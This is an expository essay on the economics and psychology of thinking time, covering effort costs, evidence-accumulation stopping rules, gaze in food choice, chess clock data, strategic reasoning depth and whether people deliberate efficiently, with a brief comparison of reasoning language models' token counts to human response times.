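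The two rules also treat duplicates differently. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person picks each of two equally good options half the time. If an exact copy of one is added, the person picks either the original or its copy two thirds of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu criticised this implication in 1960. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person who knows about the copy ignores it.

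The exponential form comes from this measure of information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that other information costs can produce other choice rules, so a modeller who assumes rational inattention still has to justify the measure. To predict thinking time, the modeller also has to assume how long a bit takes to process.

### Mental effort

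Thinking can be a burden even when the person has no other use for the time. A model that penalizes effort suits tasks that take equally long but differ in how demanding they are. It predicts that people will think less than they could, even when thinking more would not delay anything. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who could tailor treatment to each patient but saves effort by prescribing a treatment that works reasonably well for most.

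Liu and colleagues measure how much a person tailors their actions to the situation by the mutual information between situations and actions, which they call policy complexity. Someone who sees four pictures equally often has a policy complexity of 2 bits if they press a different key for each, and zero if they always press the same key. Liu and colleagues assume that the mind reads out these bits at a constant rate, so response time should rise in a straight line with policy complexity. Response time did rise with policy complexity for most of their participants.

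Four experiments tested whether mental cost also rises in a straight line. Participants saw one picture at a time and pressed a key. They had learned the one best key for each picture in practice rounds. In the first three experiments, the best key paid out 75% of the time and any other key 25%. Rounds lasted about three minutes, so quicker answers left time for more pictures.

Liu and colleagues then assumed that each person chooses the policy complexity *I* that maximises

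(V(I) − M(I)) / (RT(I) + g)

where V is the expected reward, M the mental cost, RT the response time and *g* the gap before the next picture. They compared three forms of M: no cost, a linear cost (θ₁I) and a quadratic cost (θ₁I + θ₂I²). The scores below estimate how well each version predicts data left out of the fitting. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | What varied | People analysed | No cost | Linear | Quadratic |
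|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap between pictures: 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2 | Number of pictures: 2, 4 or 6 | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 3 | Number of pictures: 2, 6 or 7 | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4 | Larger reward: 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

As Liu and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data, participants used more complex policies when the gap was longer, when there were more pictures and when the reward was larger. But their policies were generally simpler than the ones that would have earned the most. Adding a mental cost accounted for most of this shortfall, and the quadratic version did best every time. If the cost does rise faster than policy complexity, people may stop well short of what they can remember because remembering more isn't worth the effort.

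Liu and colleagues did not include the mental-cost analysis in their advance plan, and they tried only two shapes of positive cost. Another steepening curve might fit as well as the quadratic one.

The fourth experiment separates effort from the opportunity cost of time, because each trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds however fast the participant answered. If thinking had no mental cost, participants should have used the most complex policy at both reward levels, so the effect of reward is good evidence that effort matters. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the cost. Complex policies take longer, and participants lost half a cent if they took more than a second, but the model leaves out this risk. Some of the apparent mental cost may therefore be caution about the deadline.

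At the low reward, someone who always pressed the best key over 100 trials could expect to earn only about 0.08 cents more than someone who never did, compared with about $2 more at the high reward. A person who cared only about money and effort should have made no effort for 0.08 cents, but participants did. To fit the models, Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct response at the low reward felt worth 75% as much as one at the high reward, which they acknowledge was ad hoc. The case for a quadratic cost therefore rests mainly on the first three experiments. Those experiments concern the cost of remembering which key went with which picture, and the cost of thinking longer about a job offer may have a different shape.

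### Measuring the cost

A modeller who is free to choose any cost function can fit any stopping rule, so the cost function needs independent evidence, such as how thinking time changes with incentives. Suppose an experimenter sees the woman think for 32 seconds when a problem is worth $10 and 46 seconds when it is worth $20. If her price per second, *r*, is constant, the extra 14 seconds must equal *k* ln 2, so *k* is about 20. The formula for the best time then gives an *r* of about 10 cents. The $10 problem alone would not be enough to find *r* unless the experimenter already knew *k*, because she would also stop after about 32 seconds if *k* were 40 and *r* were about 11 cents.

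This calculation goes wrong if the cost has another form. If the woman were maximising her average reward rate and the experimenter doubled every payment, her thinking time wouldn't change, though thinking would still have an opportunity cost. Varying the gap between problems would show whether she was maximising her reward rate. People may also want to get the answer right for reasons other than money, as the low-reward participants in the fourth experiment suggest. An experimenter who counts only the payment will then underestimate the benefit of thinking, and therefore its cost.

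Effort-avoidance tasks measure the price of effort more directly. A person chooses between an easy task and a demanding one that takes just as long, and the experimenter raises the pay for the demanding task until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the easy task pays $1.60 and the demanding one pays $2, the person's price for the extra effort is 40 cents. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Wouter Kool and others in which people systematically avoided demanding tasks, and other studies in which people worked harder for larger rewards. But they also cite a 2025 paper by Devine and others that reports no evidence for a general tendency to avoid mental effort. A price measured on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the same person's price on another.

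Response times also depend on how much thinking a problem requires, which reasoning models may help to estimate. These are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, as tokens (words or parts of words). In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens the models produced with the time people took on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study covered seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic needed the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about coloured grids needed the most of both.

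*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between tokens and response times within each kind of problem. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range from 0.34 to 0.89. Across the seven kinds the correlation was 0.97, but it is based on only seven averages.

Some of the match may come from the length of the problems, since longer ones take longer to read. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people choose between two explanations for a pair of events, with 160 pairs in all. After he adjusted for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. A language model without reasoning training reached 0.20 and its reasoning counterpart reached 0.33, but that difference could be due to chance. So reading time doesn't explain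 all of the match, but it isn't clear how much reasoning training adds.

Critics have also objected that two systems can find the same problems hard without solving them in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept this. They claim that the problems place similar demands on both systems, not that both use the same mechanism.

Hu and Wang tested whether the match changes when two of the models run at low, medium or high "effort", a setting meant to control how much they write. The correlations hardly changed, and the statistical test was inconclusive. But the setting barely affected the number of tokens on arithmetic problems and had only modest effects elsewhere, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model did much more or less thinking.

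Even a perfect correlation between token counts and human thinking time would leave the cost of that time unknown. If people came to value their time more and spent half as long on every problem, the correlation would stay the same. Token counts might help a modeller estimate *k*, how slowly thinking yields benefits on a given problem. To estimate *r*, the cost of thinking time, the modeller has to find out what people will give up to think for longer.

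## Modelling thought as the gathering of noisy evidence

After putting a price on thinking time, a modeller still has to specify how the benefit of thinking changes with time. For the woman in the experiment, a formula simply assumed that the benefit rose towards $10 and levelled off. A common way to derive such a curve is to treat thinking as gathering evidence from one's own mind. Each memory or imagined outcome gives the person a little information about which option is better, though some of these samples favour the worse option.

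### A fixed number of samples

Suppose a bookseller has a long queue of customers, and each asks him which of two novels to buy, with a different pair each time. He can recall earlier readers one by one and which novel each preferred. Each memory takes him a second and favours the better novel with probability 0.7. If he goes with the majority, he names the better novel 70% of the time after one memory, 78% after three and 84% after five.

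How many readers he should recall depends on how long each sale takes after he decides. The table shows how often he names the better novel when a sale takes 4 seconds and when it takes 20.

| Memories per customer | Accuracy | Correct per hour, 4-second sales | Correct per hour, 20-second sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 90 |
| 1 | 70% | 504 | 120 |
| 3 | 78% | 403 | 123 |
| 5 | 84% | 335 | 121 |

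Using three memories instead of one makes him about 12% more accurate. If a sale takes 4 seconds, the extra memories make each customer take 40% longer, so he should stop at one. If a sale takes 20 seconds, they add less than 10% to the time, and three memories are best by a small margin.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, analysed choices like these with a stricter standard of success. Their samples are possible states of the world, like the flat hunter's imagined years, and a choice is correct only if it suits the state that turns out to be real. In the bookshop, his recommendation would be correct only if this particular customer preferred that novel. His accuracy would then match the flat hunter's, at 58% with one sample and 61% with three. He should stop at one memory even with 20-second sales, and with 4-second sales he would do better to recommend a novel at random.

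Vul and colleagues treated every value of the probability as equally likely, rather than fixing it at 0.7. On that assumption, a random guess is right half the time, one sample raises this to 67%, three raise it to 70%, and no number of samples could raise it above 75%. So the first sample brings two thirds of the possible improvement. If a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, they found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. The best number of samples rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. People's response times follow a similar pattern, which psychologists call the Hick–Hyman law.

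Some evidence suggests that people decide from a few samples. In one study that Vul and colleagues discuss, participants estimated a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as widely as the plausible times, as one would expect if each person had thought of one or two cakes. The spread could also have arisen because participants knew different cakes. But in other studies the same person guessed twice, and the errors in the two guesses were independent, which is harder to explain by differences in knowledge.

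### Stopping at a boundary

A fixed number of samples wastes time. If the bookseller means to recall five readers and the first three agree, the other two can't change his recommendation. If he instead stops as soon as one novel is two votes ahead, he still names the better novel 84% of the time, but needs only 3.4 memories on average instead of five. With 20-second sales, he makes 130 correct recommendations an hour. Vul and colleagues also tried rules of this kind, and the best average number of samples hardly changed.

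The drift-diffusion model is a continuous version of this rule. Noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a stopping boundary, the amount of evidence for one option at which a person stops thinking and chooses. For a choice between a left and a right option, the evidence after *t* seconds is

Z(t) = δt + α√2 · B(t)

Here δ is how much better the left option is than the right, so it is negative if the right one is better. The noise comes from B(t), a continuous random walk called Brownian motion. After *t* seconds, B(t) has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √t. α sets the strength of the noise. The person takes the left option if Z(t) climbs to b(t), and the right option if it falls to −b(t). The model predicts both what the person chooses and how long they take.

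The best boundary is constant if the person knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which one is better. The bookseller is in this position if he knows that 70% of his memories will favour the better novel. A novel that is two votes ahead is 84% likely to be the better one, whether the score is 2–0 or 12–10, because a vote for one novel cancels a vote for the other. His belief and his prospects if he goes on are therefore the same at both scores, so he should stop at both or at neither.

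The boundary is lower when each memory costs more. If the better novel is worth 10 points more than the other and each memory costs 0.5 points, he should stop at a lead of two. If each memory costs 0.2 points, he should wait for a lead of three. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a problem of this kind in 1947, as a test between two hypotheses. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved the version with beliefs and payoffs in 1949.

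### When the size of the difference is unknown

Most people choosing between two novels, or two flats, don't know how much better the better one is. Suppose the bookseller thinks that the share of readers who prefer the first novel could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. A score of 2–0 now makes the leading novel 88% likely to be the more popular one, but a score of 12–10 makes it only 66% likely. He should probably stop at 12–10 despite being less sure, because that score suggests that readers like the two novels about equally, so he loses little if he picks the wrong one.

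Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki worked out the best boundary for this case in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), later revised as *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018). In their model, the chooser starts with a normally distributed belief about the value of each option, revises both beliefs as evidence comes in, and incurs a constant cost per second. The chooser should stop once the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which falls steadily towards zero over time.

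It falls for two reasons. A chooser who already has a lot of evidence will not change their estimates much after another second of thought. And if the estimates are still close after a long time, the options are probably about equally good. For long decisions, the best boundary on the evidence itself is approximately

b(t) ≈ 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

where *c* is the cost per second and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the chooser's initial belief about each option. A larger σ₀ raises the boundary. Fudenberg and colleagues expect σ₀ to be larger for houses than for lunches, so people should spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value happens to be the same.

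The slope of the boundary determines how accuracy changes with time. Among choices that a person makes at time *t*, the odds of a correct choice are

correct : incorrect = exp(|δ| · b(t) / α²) : 1

In this formula, only the height of the boundary changes with time. For a given pair of options, later choices are therefore less accurate if the boundary is falling, more accurate if it is rising, and equally accurate if it is flat. Suppose *c* is 0.05, α and σ₀ are both 1, and one option is better by 1. The boundary is then about 1 after 9 seconds and about 0.5 after 19 seconds. Choices are right 73% of the time at 9 seconds and 62% at 19 seconds.

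With a flat boundary, slow and fast choices are equally accurate, even though a person who has thought for longer has more evidence. People who choose when to stop will stop early if the evidence happens to be strong, so the slow choices are the ones for which the evidence was weak or mixed. This exactly offsets the benefit of the extra time. If an experimenter interrupted people at fixed times instead, accuracy would rise with time. With the same figures, people would be right 76% of the time after one second and 92% after four.

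When interpreting slow mistakes, a modeller should allow for the possibility that accuracy on a particular pair of options rises with time before it falls. The threshold on the estimates always falls, but the boundary on the evidence may rise at first, because it takes more and more evidence to move the estimates apart by a given amount. Fudenberg and colleagues prove only that accuracy cannot rise with time on average over many pairs, if the chooser is right about how much options tend to differ.

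Mixing easy and hard problems can also make slow choices less accurate than quick ones, even if the boundary is flat. With a boundary of 2 and α at 1, a person is right 98% of the time when the options differ by 2, and 73% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The person reaches the boundary sooner on easy problems, so most of their quick choices are on those problems. Slow mistakes in pooled data are therefore weak evidence that the boundary falls.

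The pattern can reverse when we compare different people. Someone whose time is more valuable should have a lower boundary, so they decide sooner and make more mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who answered more quickly on a given task were less likely to be right. Each of those people might still be more accurate on their own quick answers than on their slow ones.

### The food-choice data

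Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on data from a 2010 experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. The 39 participants, who had been asked not to eat for three hours, rated 70 foods from −10 to 10. Each then made 100 choices between two foods, knowing they would have to eat their choice from one of those trials. Fudenberg and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the person took the food they had rated higher.

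The 2015 working paper compared average decision times with a simulation. For a given kind of pair, people made the more common choice faster than the less common one. The simulation with a falling boundary showed the same pattern, whereas a flat boundary predicts no difference.

The published version fits a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht) to each person. The boundary is flat if *h* is zero, but *h* differed significantly from zero for 36 of the 39 people. The curve also fitted 30 of them better than an exponentially falling boundary that earlier researchers had used.

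A direct comparison of decision times gives weaker support. Only 12 people had a statistically significant difference in average time between their correct and incorrect choices, though all 12 were quicker when correct. Seven people were slower when correct, but not significantly. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that each person may have made too few mistakes to detect an effect.

The fitted boundaries also depend on treating the gap between two ratings as the true difference in value. If someone's ratings are imprecise, two pairs with the same gap may differ in difficulty. Slow choices would then come mostly from the harder pairs, and would be less accurate even with a flat boundary. A later experiment by Bhui avoids this problem. Participants judged whether more dots were moving left or right, and their pay depended on how many dots moved in the direction they chose, so the experimenter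 knew the true difference. Quicker decisions were again more accurate, and a falling boundary fitted better than a flat one.

### Any boundary can be optimal

All these results assume that each second costs the same. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost can vary freely over time, every stopping boundary is optimal for some cost function, whether or not the chooser knows the size of the difference. So a person whose boundary rises, falls or zigzags could be thinking with perfect efficiency, given the right costs.

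The man with two jobs shows why. Suppose he has time for one last piece of thinking, the evening of sums. As before, it is worth 0.40 to him if the jobs are 1 point apart and 0.06 if they are 3 points apart. If a modeller sees him stop whenever the gap is at least 1 point, the modeller can make this exactly the right policy by setting the cost of thinking at 0.40. If he goes on thinking until the gap reaches 3 points, the modeller can set the cost at 0.06 instead.

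The modeller can then move back to the previous piece of thinking, work out what it is worth at the gap where the man stops, and set its cost equal to that value. There is always a cost that fits, because every moment has its own boundary and its own cost. The resulting costs may look implausible, but the modeller can't rule them out from the man's choices or response times.

This seriously limits what a modeller can infer about rationality from response times, so the modeller needs independent evidence about the cost of thinking. It is also hard to tell why a boundary falls. The chooser may be realising that the options are about equally good, or a deadline may be raising the cost of each further second.

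To make the model testable, the modeller has to settle four things before looking at the stopping times:

- How the cost changes over time. An experimenter can charge a fixed price per second, for example, or measure the price of time on another task.
- What the chooser believes about how much the options tend to differ. Practice on similar problems can teach them this.
- What kind of noise the evidence contains. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that without the assumption of Brownian motion, the model could fit any pattern of choices and times.
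- How much better one option really is, in the same units throughout. In the food-choice analysis, even one unknown factor for converting ratings into values would have left several sets of parameters fitting equally well.

Given the value difference and the kind of noise, the modeller can work out α and the whole boundary from the choices and times, then compare that boundary with the ones that a constant cost allows. If the chooser's initial beliefs are normally distributed, only *c* and σ₀ remain to be fitted, and most conceivable boundaries do not match any values of these two numbers. An even better test would be to estimate both at one price of time and use them to predict the boundary at another.

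### Choosing what to look at

So far, the evidence about both options has arrived at the same time. But someone choosing between two snacks usually looks at one and then the other, so they have to decide where to look as well as when to stop.

With two options, the best policy can be simple. In *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021) study how a person should divide a fixed amount of attention among several sources. Under fairly weak conditions on the person's initial beliefs, they should start with the most informative source alone, add others at fixed times, and end with a constant mixture. This plan doesn't depend on what they learn or when they will stop. If the man with two jobs is less sure about B than about A, and knowing about one tells him nothing about the other, he should study B until he is equally unsure about both, then divide his attention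 equally. Liang and colleagues also show that the link between speed and accuracy still holds when the chooser starts out knowing more about one option, or when the values of the two options are related.

The plan works because a choice between two options depends on a single number, the difference between their values. A choice among three options can't be reduced to one number, and the best place to look depends on what the person has found so far. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) treats the problem as a meta-level Markov decision process, like the one for the pension and the commute. At each moment, the person can look at one item and receive a noisy sample of its value, or stop and take the item that seems best. Sampling and moving the eyes to another item both have a cost.

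They found that a good policy is to look at items whose values are uncertain and close to the best. With three items, these are mostly the two that currently seem best, because looking at the third is unlikely to change the choice unless the person knows very little about it.

Callaway and colleagues compared this policy with eye movements in the 2010 experiment and in a similar one with three foods. They fitted one set of parameters to half the trials in both experiments and predicted the other half. In the fitted model, moving the eyes cost about as much as a quarter of a second of looking. Several of its predictions held:

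- People tended to turn to the food they had looked at less.
- With three foods, they were about as likely to look at the worst one as at any other to begin with, but this became much less likely as the trial went on. This suggests that they were following estimates formed during the decision. If attractive foods had simply caught their eye, they should have avoided the worst one from the start.
- With three foods, people who had looked at two were more likely to return to the first, instead of trying the third, if they had rated the first highly.
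- With two foods, the rating of the first food had little effect on how long they looked at it before moving on.

The model also made some clear errors. It overestimated how long people would take over hard choices among three foods, and with two foods it too often predicted that they would decide after looking at only one. Callaway and colleagues also had to assume that people expected the foods to be worse than they were, with an average value only 58% of the true one. People in a laboratory might expect this, but the researchers inferred it from the same choices and eye movements they wanted to explain.

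People also tend to choose the food they looked at last. A popular explanation, the attentional drift-diffusion model, is that people discount the value of whichever item they aren't looking at. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, derive a related effect from an optimal policy. They assume that attention makes information more reliable and that people move their eyes to gather information efficiently. Their model reproduces the biases linking people's gaze to their choices.

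More recent evidence makes these explanations less convincing. Suppose the unattended food is discounted to 30% of its value. Looking from a food rated 6 to one rated 5 then changes the difference between their discounted values by 7.7 points, while looking from a food rated 2 to one rated 1 changes it by only 2.1. The last look should therefore matter more when both foods are attractive. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested this prediction in four food-choice datasets and found either no such effect or the opposite one.

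If looking at a food makes a person more likely to choose it, people who choose a food they had rated lower should have spent especially long looking at it. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this second prediction in seven data sets and found no significant difference in looking time between these choices and ordinary ones. They report that models in which people direct their gaze optimally make the same mistaken prediction.

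Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people often make up their minds first, then look at the food they have chosen while they move to press the key. This explains why the last look predicts the choice, but it doesn't fully explain why people look longer overall at what they choose. In other experiments, researchers changed how long people looked at each option, and people more often chose the one they had seen for longer. Gaze therefore probably affects some decisions and follows others. A modeller who treats every look as part of the deliberation will overestimate how long people think, and the error will be greatest for the last look. Earlier looks, such as the return to a promising first food, are better evidence of how people gather information.

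## Testing whether people think longer when it pays

People who think efficiently spend longer on a decision when more thought is likely to improve it, and less when their time is more valuable. But a person could do both and still spend twice as long as they should on every decision. It is therefore easier to show that thinking time changes in the right direction than that it is the right length.

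### Online chess

Chess clocks record how long players think about each move, and a computer can estimate how much they stood to gain by thinking. Russek and colleagues analysed about 12.5 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. Each player starts with a fixed amount of time and loses if it runs out. In some games, the clock also adds a few seconds after every move. The analysis covers the 15th to the 75th turn of each game, counting both players' turns, which leaves out most memorised openings and the ends of very long games.

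To measure the benefit of thinking, they ran the chess program Stockfish on each position at two depths. A search to depth 1 stood in for the player's first impression. A search to depth 15, at which Stockfish plays better than a grandmaster, stood in for the truth. They converted the deep search's evaluations into a probability of winning, U, and defined the benefit as

ΔU = U(best move after the deep search) − U(best move after the shallow search)

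If both searches lead to the same move, ΔU is zero. In one example, the shallow search favours capturing a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that White could then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black can prevent this by offering to trade queens. A player who thinks long enough to see this avoids losing the game, so ΔU is large.

Players took longer over moves with a larger ΔU in all 11 time settings. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds longer in 600-second games. Both increases are about 1.1% of the starting time. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. This might have been because Stockfish's initial evaluations are more like a strong player's. Russek and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the pattern remained.

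Players can't know ΔU before they think, because they would need to know the best move already. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected benefit of thinking. They considered five promising moves in each position and modelled the player's belief about each move's value as a normal distribution. The mean was the shallow evaluation, and the standard deviation was the size of the error in that evaluation. Thinking has a high expected benefit when several of these distributions overlap.

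The expected benefit predicted move times better than the actual benefit. Even when the actual benefit was zero, players thought for longer in positions where the expected benefit was higher. They could not have known that their first idea was the best one. But Russek and colleagues took the standard deviations from the deep search, so their calculation assumes that players can accurately judge how reliable their first impressions are.

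### The cost of clock time

Russek and colleagues measured the cost of thinking separately, from how often people won. For each time setting, they counted the proportion of players who went on to win with *T* seconds left and a position worth U. If this proportion is V(T, U), using up ΔT seconds costs

c(ΔT) = V(T, U) − V(T − ΔT, U)

The analysis used only moves for which the opponent still had plenty of time, because the two players' clocks tend to run down together. The cost of thinking rose faster than the time spent, and it was higher when the player had less time left.

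A simple formula with both properties is c(ΔT) = a(ΔT/T)^b, where *b* is greater than 1. The longest that a player should be willing to think for a benefit of ΔU is then

ΔT_max = T(ΔU/a)^(1/b)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, a player with 100 seconds left should spend at most 20 seconds to raise the chance of winning by 0.04, and at most 40 seconds to raise it by 0.16. With 200 seconds left, both limits double. The measured costs similarly implied that players should spend longer when the benefit is larger, though less than proportionally, and longer in games with more time or larger increments. Their actual move times followed all these patterns.

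Russek and colleagues did not use move times to work out the cost of thinking, so they could not simply have picked a cost function that made players look efficient. They did use one adjustable number to convert Stockfish's computing time into human thinking time when predicting average move times.

The shape of the relationship is weaker evidence about the cost. Move times rose less and less steeply as the benefit grew, which we would expect if each extra second cost more than the last. But diminishing returns to thinking produce the same shape when the cost per second is constant, as they did for the woman in the experiment. Russek and colleagues' model has no diminishing returns because it treats thinking as all or nothing, but real players probably improve their choice gradually.

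Russek and colleagues also consider the Hick–Hyman law, which links response times to the number of options. If positions with more plausible moves also tend to have a larger benefit from thinking longer, the law could bend the curve without players weighing any costs. They reply that it would not explain why players take longer when they have more time or a larger increment.

The win rates are therefore the best evidence that clock time becomes more valuable, but they are only correlations. A confusing game may leave a player short of time and also make them more likely to lose, so some of the measured effect of losing time could be due to the confusion.

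The model also fits less well within a game. It predicts that players speed up steadily as their clock runs down. But move times depended less on the remaining time than predicted, and players were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left. They may move fast early on because they know the openings by heart, while Stockfish has to compute them.

Players also thought for different lengths of time under different time settings, even when the time left, the position value and the benefit were the same. They should have thought for equally long, and memorised openings don't explain the difference. Russek and colleagues suggest that people may learn a typical pace for each setting and reuse it. This habit would produce sensible averages across settings but leave some players too slow in their last minute. Chess is also a favourable place to look for good thinking habits, since regular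 players get a lot of practice and a quick result each time.

### Planning by clicking

Russek and colleagues couldn't observe chess players' thoughts, so they had to infer their thinking from the time they took. In experiments published in 2022, Frederick Callaway, Thomas Griffiths and others made each step of planning visible. Participants chose a route through a diagram in which each stop carried a gain or a loss. The amounts were hidden, but participants could click on a stop to reveal its amount for a small fee. The experimenters could therefore set the price of each planning step, and calculate the best sequence of clicks by modelling the choice of clicks as a meta-level Markov decision process.

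Suppose one route always gives 0 points and the other passes a single stop that is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points. Clicking on that stop lets the participant take the second route only when it gains points, which is worth 5 points on average. If a click costs 1 point, the participant should click. If the stop could gain or lose only 1 point, a click would be worth half a point on average, and the participant should choose without looking.

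Callaway and others found that no simple rule was best in every diagram. Following up the most promising route so far was close to optimal in some and poor in others. Participants changed their strategies to suit the diagram, and the optimal model described their behaviour better overall than any single heuristic did. Their behaviour still differed systematically from the model's predictions, perhaps because the model left out some mental limits.

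But the price of a click is a cost of getting information rather than a cost of thinking. The experiments are good evidence that people buy information in a sensible order. That they think through possibilities in their heads in the same way is a further assumption, though the chess results make it more plausible.

### Depth of reasoning in games

When the outcome depends on another person, thinking further can mean going through another round of "what will they expect me to do?" Economists call the number of rounds a player's depth of reasoning. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised a game to study it. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one token less than the other gets 20 extra tokens.

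A player who ignores the bonus asks for 20. A player who expects this asks for 19 and receives 39 tokens. Someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In the usual models of such games, each person reasons a fixed number of steps, whatever the payoffs.

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta modelled players as taking another step of reasoning only if it seems worth more than the effort. They tested this with a version of the game in which players also got 10 extra tokens if they both asked for the same amount. The reasoning then ends at 11, because a player who expects the other to ask for 11 gets 21 tokens by also asking for 11, but only 20 by going back to 20.

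In some rounds the experimenters raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 tokens to 80. They also changed whom participants believed they were playing against, for example by grouping participants by field of study or test score. Participants tended to ask for less when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated, as the model predicts.

An experimenter can't infer a player's depth of reasoning from their number alone, because the choice also depends on what the player expects the opponent to do. Suppose a player could reason through five steps but expects the opponent to take only one. That opponent would ask for 19, so the player should ask for 18, just as someone who could manage only two steps would. A player who asks for more against a weaker opponent may therefore be responding sensibly to that opponent rather than thinking less.

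A larger bonus might also lead a player who is uncertain about the opponent's request to ask for less, even if the player thinks no further. Leaving aside the payment for a tie, a player who asks for 18 instead of 20 gives up 2 tokens for a chance of the bonus. With a bonus of 20, this raises the player's expected winnings if there is more than a 10% chance that the opponent will ask for 19. With a bonus of 80, the chance need only exceed 2.5%.

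Alaoui and Penta also varied what participants believed about their opponents' beliefs. This helps separate how far a person can reason from how far they expect others to. In a more theoretical 2022 article, they worked out conditions under which a person's step-by-step reasoning can be described as comparing costs and benefits.

### Why close decisions take longer

One of the simplest tests of efficient thinking is to compare how long people take to choose between options close in value and between options far apart. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, gave 712 people 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each person had a one-in-six chance of receiving their choice from one of the questions.

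The researchers used people's choices to estimate how steeply each of three groups discounted future money. The online group's discount rate was 0.005 a day, so $55 in 117 days was worth 55 / (1 + 0.005 × 117), or about $35 today. That makes it easy to choose $54 now over $55 later. If the later sum were about $86, the two options would be worth nearly the same.

People took longer when the options were closer in value. After allowing for practice and leaving out the first two questions, Chabris and colleagues found that the gap in value explained 54% of the variation in average decision time across questions. This is a close fit for such a simple measure, but averaging over many people removes most of the noise, and individual response times were much less predictable.

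Chabris and colleagues concluded that people decide how long to think by weighing the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes. They argued that when one option is clearly better, more thinking is unlikely to change the choice. But people would also take longer over close decisions even if they ignored the time spent. In a drift-diffusion model with a fixed stopping boundary, evidence takes longer to reach the boundary when the options are similar.

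Suppose a woman makes a long series of choices between two options, with a boundary of 2 and noise of strength α = 1. She takes 0.96 seconds on average when the choice is easy, with one option better by 2 points, and 1.85 seconds when it is hard, with a difference of only 0.5. If she wins the difference when she is right and loses it when she is wrong, thinking earns her an average of 1.93 points on an easy choice and 0.23 on a hard one. She thinks nearly twice as long about the hard choice but gains only about an eighth as much.

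This looks wasteful, and some economists have treated it as evidence against rational choice. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, show that it need not be. They consider a choice between two gambles, where R has the higher expected utility and L the lower. If π(t) is the probability of choosing R after *t* seconds, the person should stop when

(EU(R) − EU(L)) × dπ/dt = the value of one more second spent elsewhere

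A smaller gap between the gambles reduces the first factor, since a mistake matters less. But it can increase the second, because the person still has more to learn. Suppose that after one second she is 98% likely to be right about two gambles 10 points apart, and 60% likely to be right about two gambles 2 points apart. Further thought could gain her at most 0.2 points on average on the first pair, but up to 0.8 on the second. So it may be worth thinking longer about the second pair, even though a mistake there matters less.

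She also begins without knowing how large the gap is. As with the man's two jobs, a near-tie makes thinking pointless only if she is already confident that the options are nearly equal. An experimenter who calculates that two options are almost tied uses information the chooser may still be looking for.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij had 112 students choose between pairs of gambles and randomly varied how much each second of thought cost them. When time cost more, students decided faster and chose less consistently, but their risk aversion did not change significantly. This is clearer evidence that people adjust how long they think than the response times on close decisions, because a person with a fixed boundary would not have sped up.

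The slower decisions contained more errors, as one would expect when some pairs are harder than others. The random changes in the cost of time were unrelated to difficulty, so Hausfeld and Resnjanskij used only the differences in decision time that these changes produced. In that comparison, spending more time made errors less likely.

### When stopping sooner pays

In 2016, Oud and others found stronger evidence that people waste time on close decisions. Their participants had a limited total time for a series of choices, so time spent on one choice left less for the others. They spent too long on choices where one option was only slightly better than the other. When the experimenters cut them off for taking too long, the participants allocated their time better and earned more.

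Slowness on close decisions is consistent with efficient thinking, but this improvement is much harder to reconcile with it. Participants could have chosen to stop when the experimenters cut them off. Because they did better with the cut-off, their own way of deciding was worse than another that seems to have been open to them. The result also doesn't depend on which cost function the modeller chooses, since the time saved was valuable for the other choices.

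Unmeasured mental effort can't explain the result, because it would have made participants stop too early. They may have cared about being right for its own sake, and given up some money for it. Another possibility is that tracking the time takes effort, which the cut-off saved them. In that case, they would have been closer to efficient than their earnings suggest.

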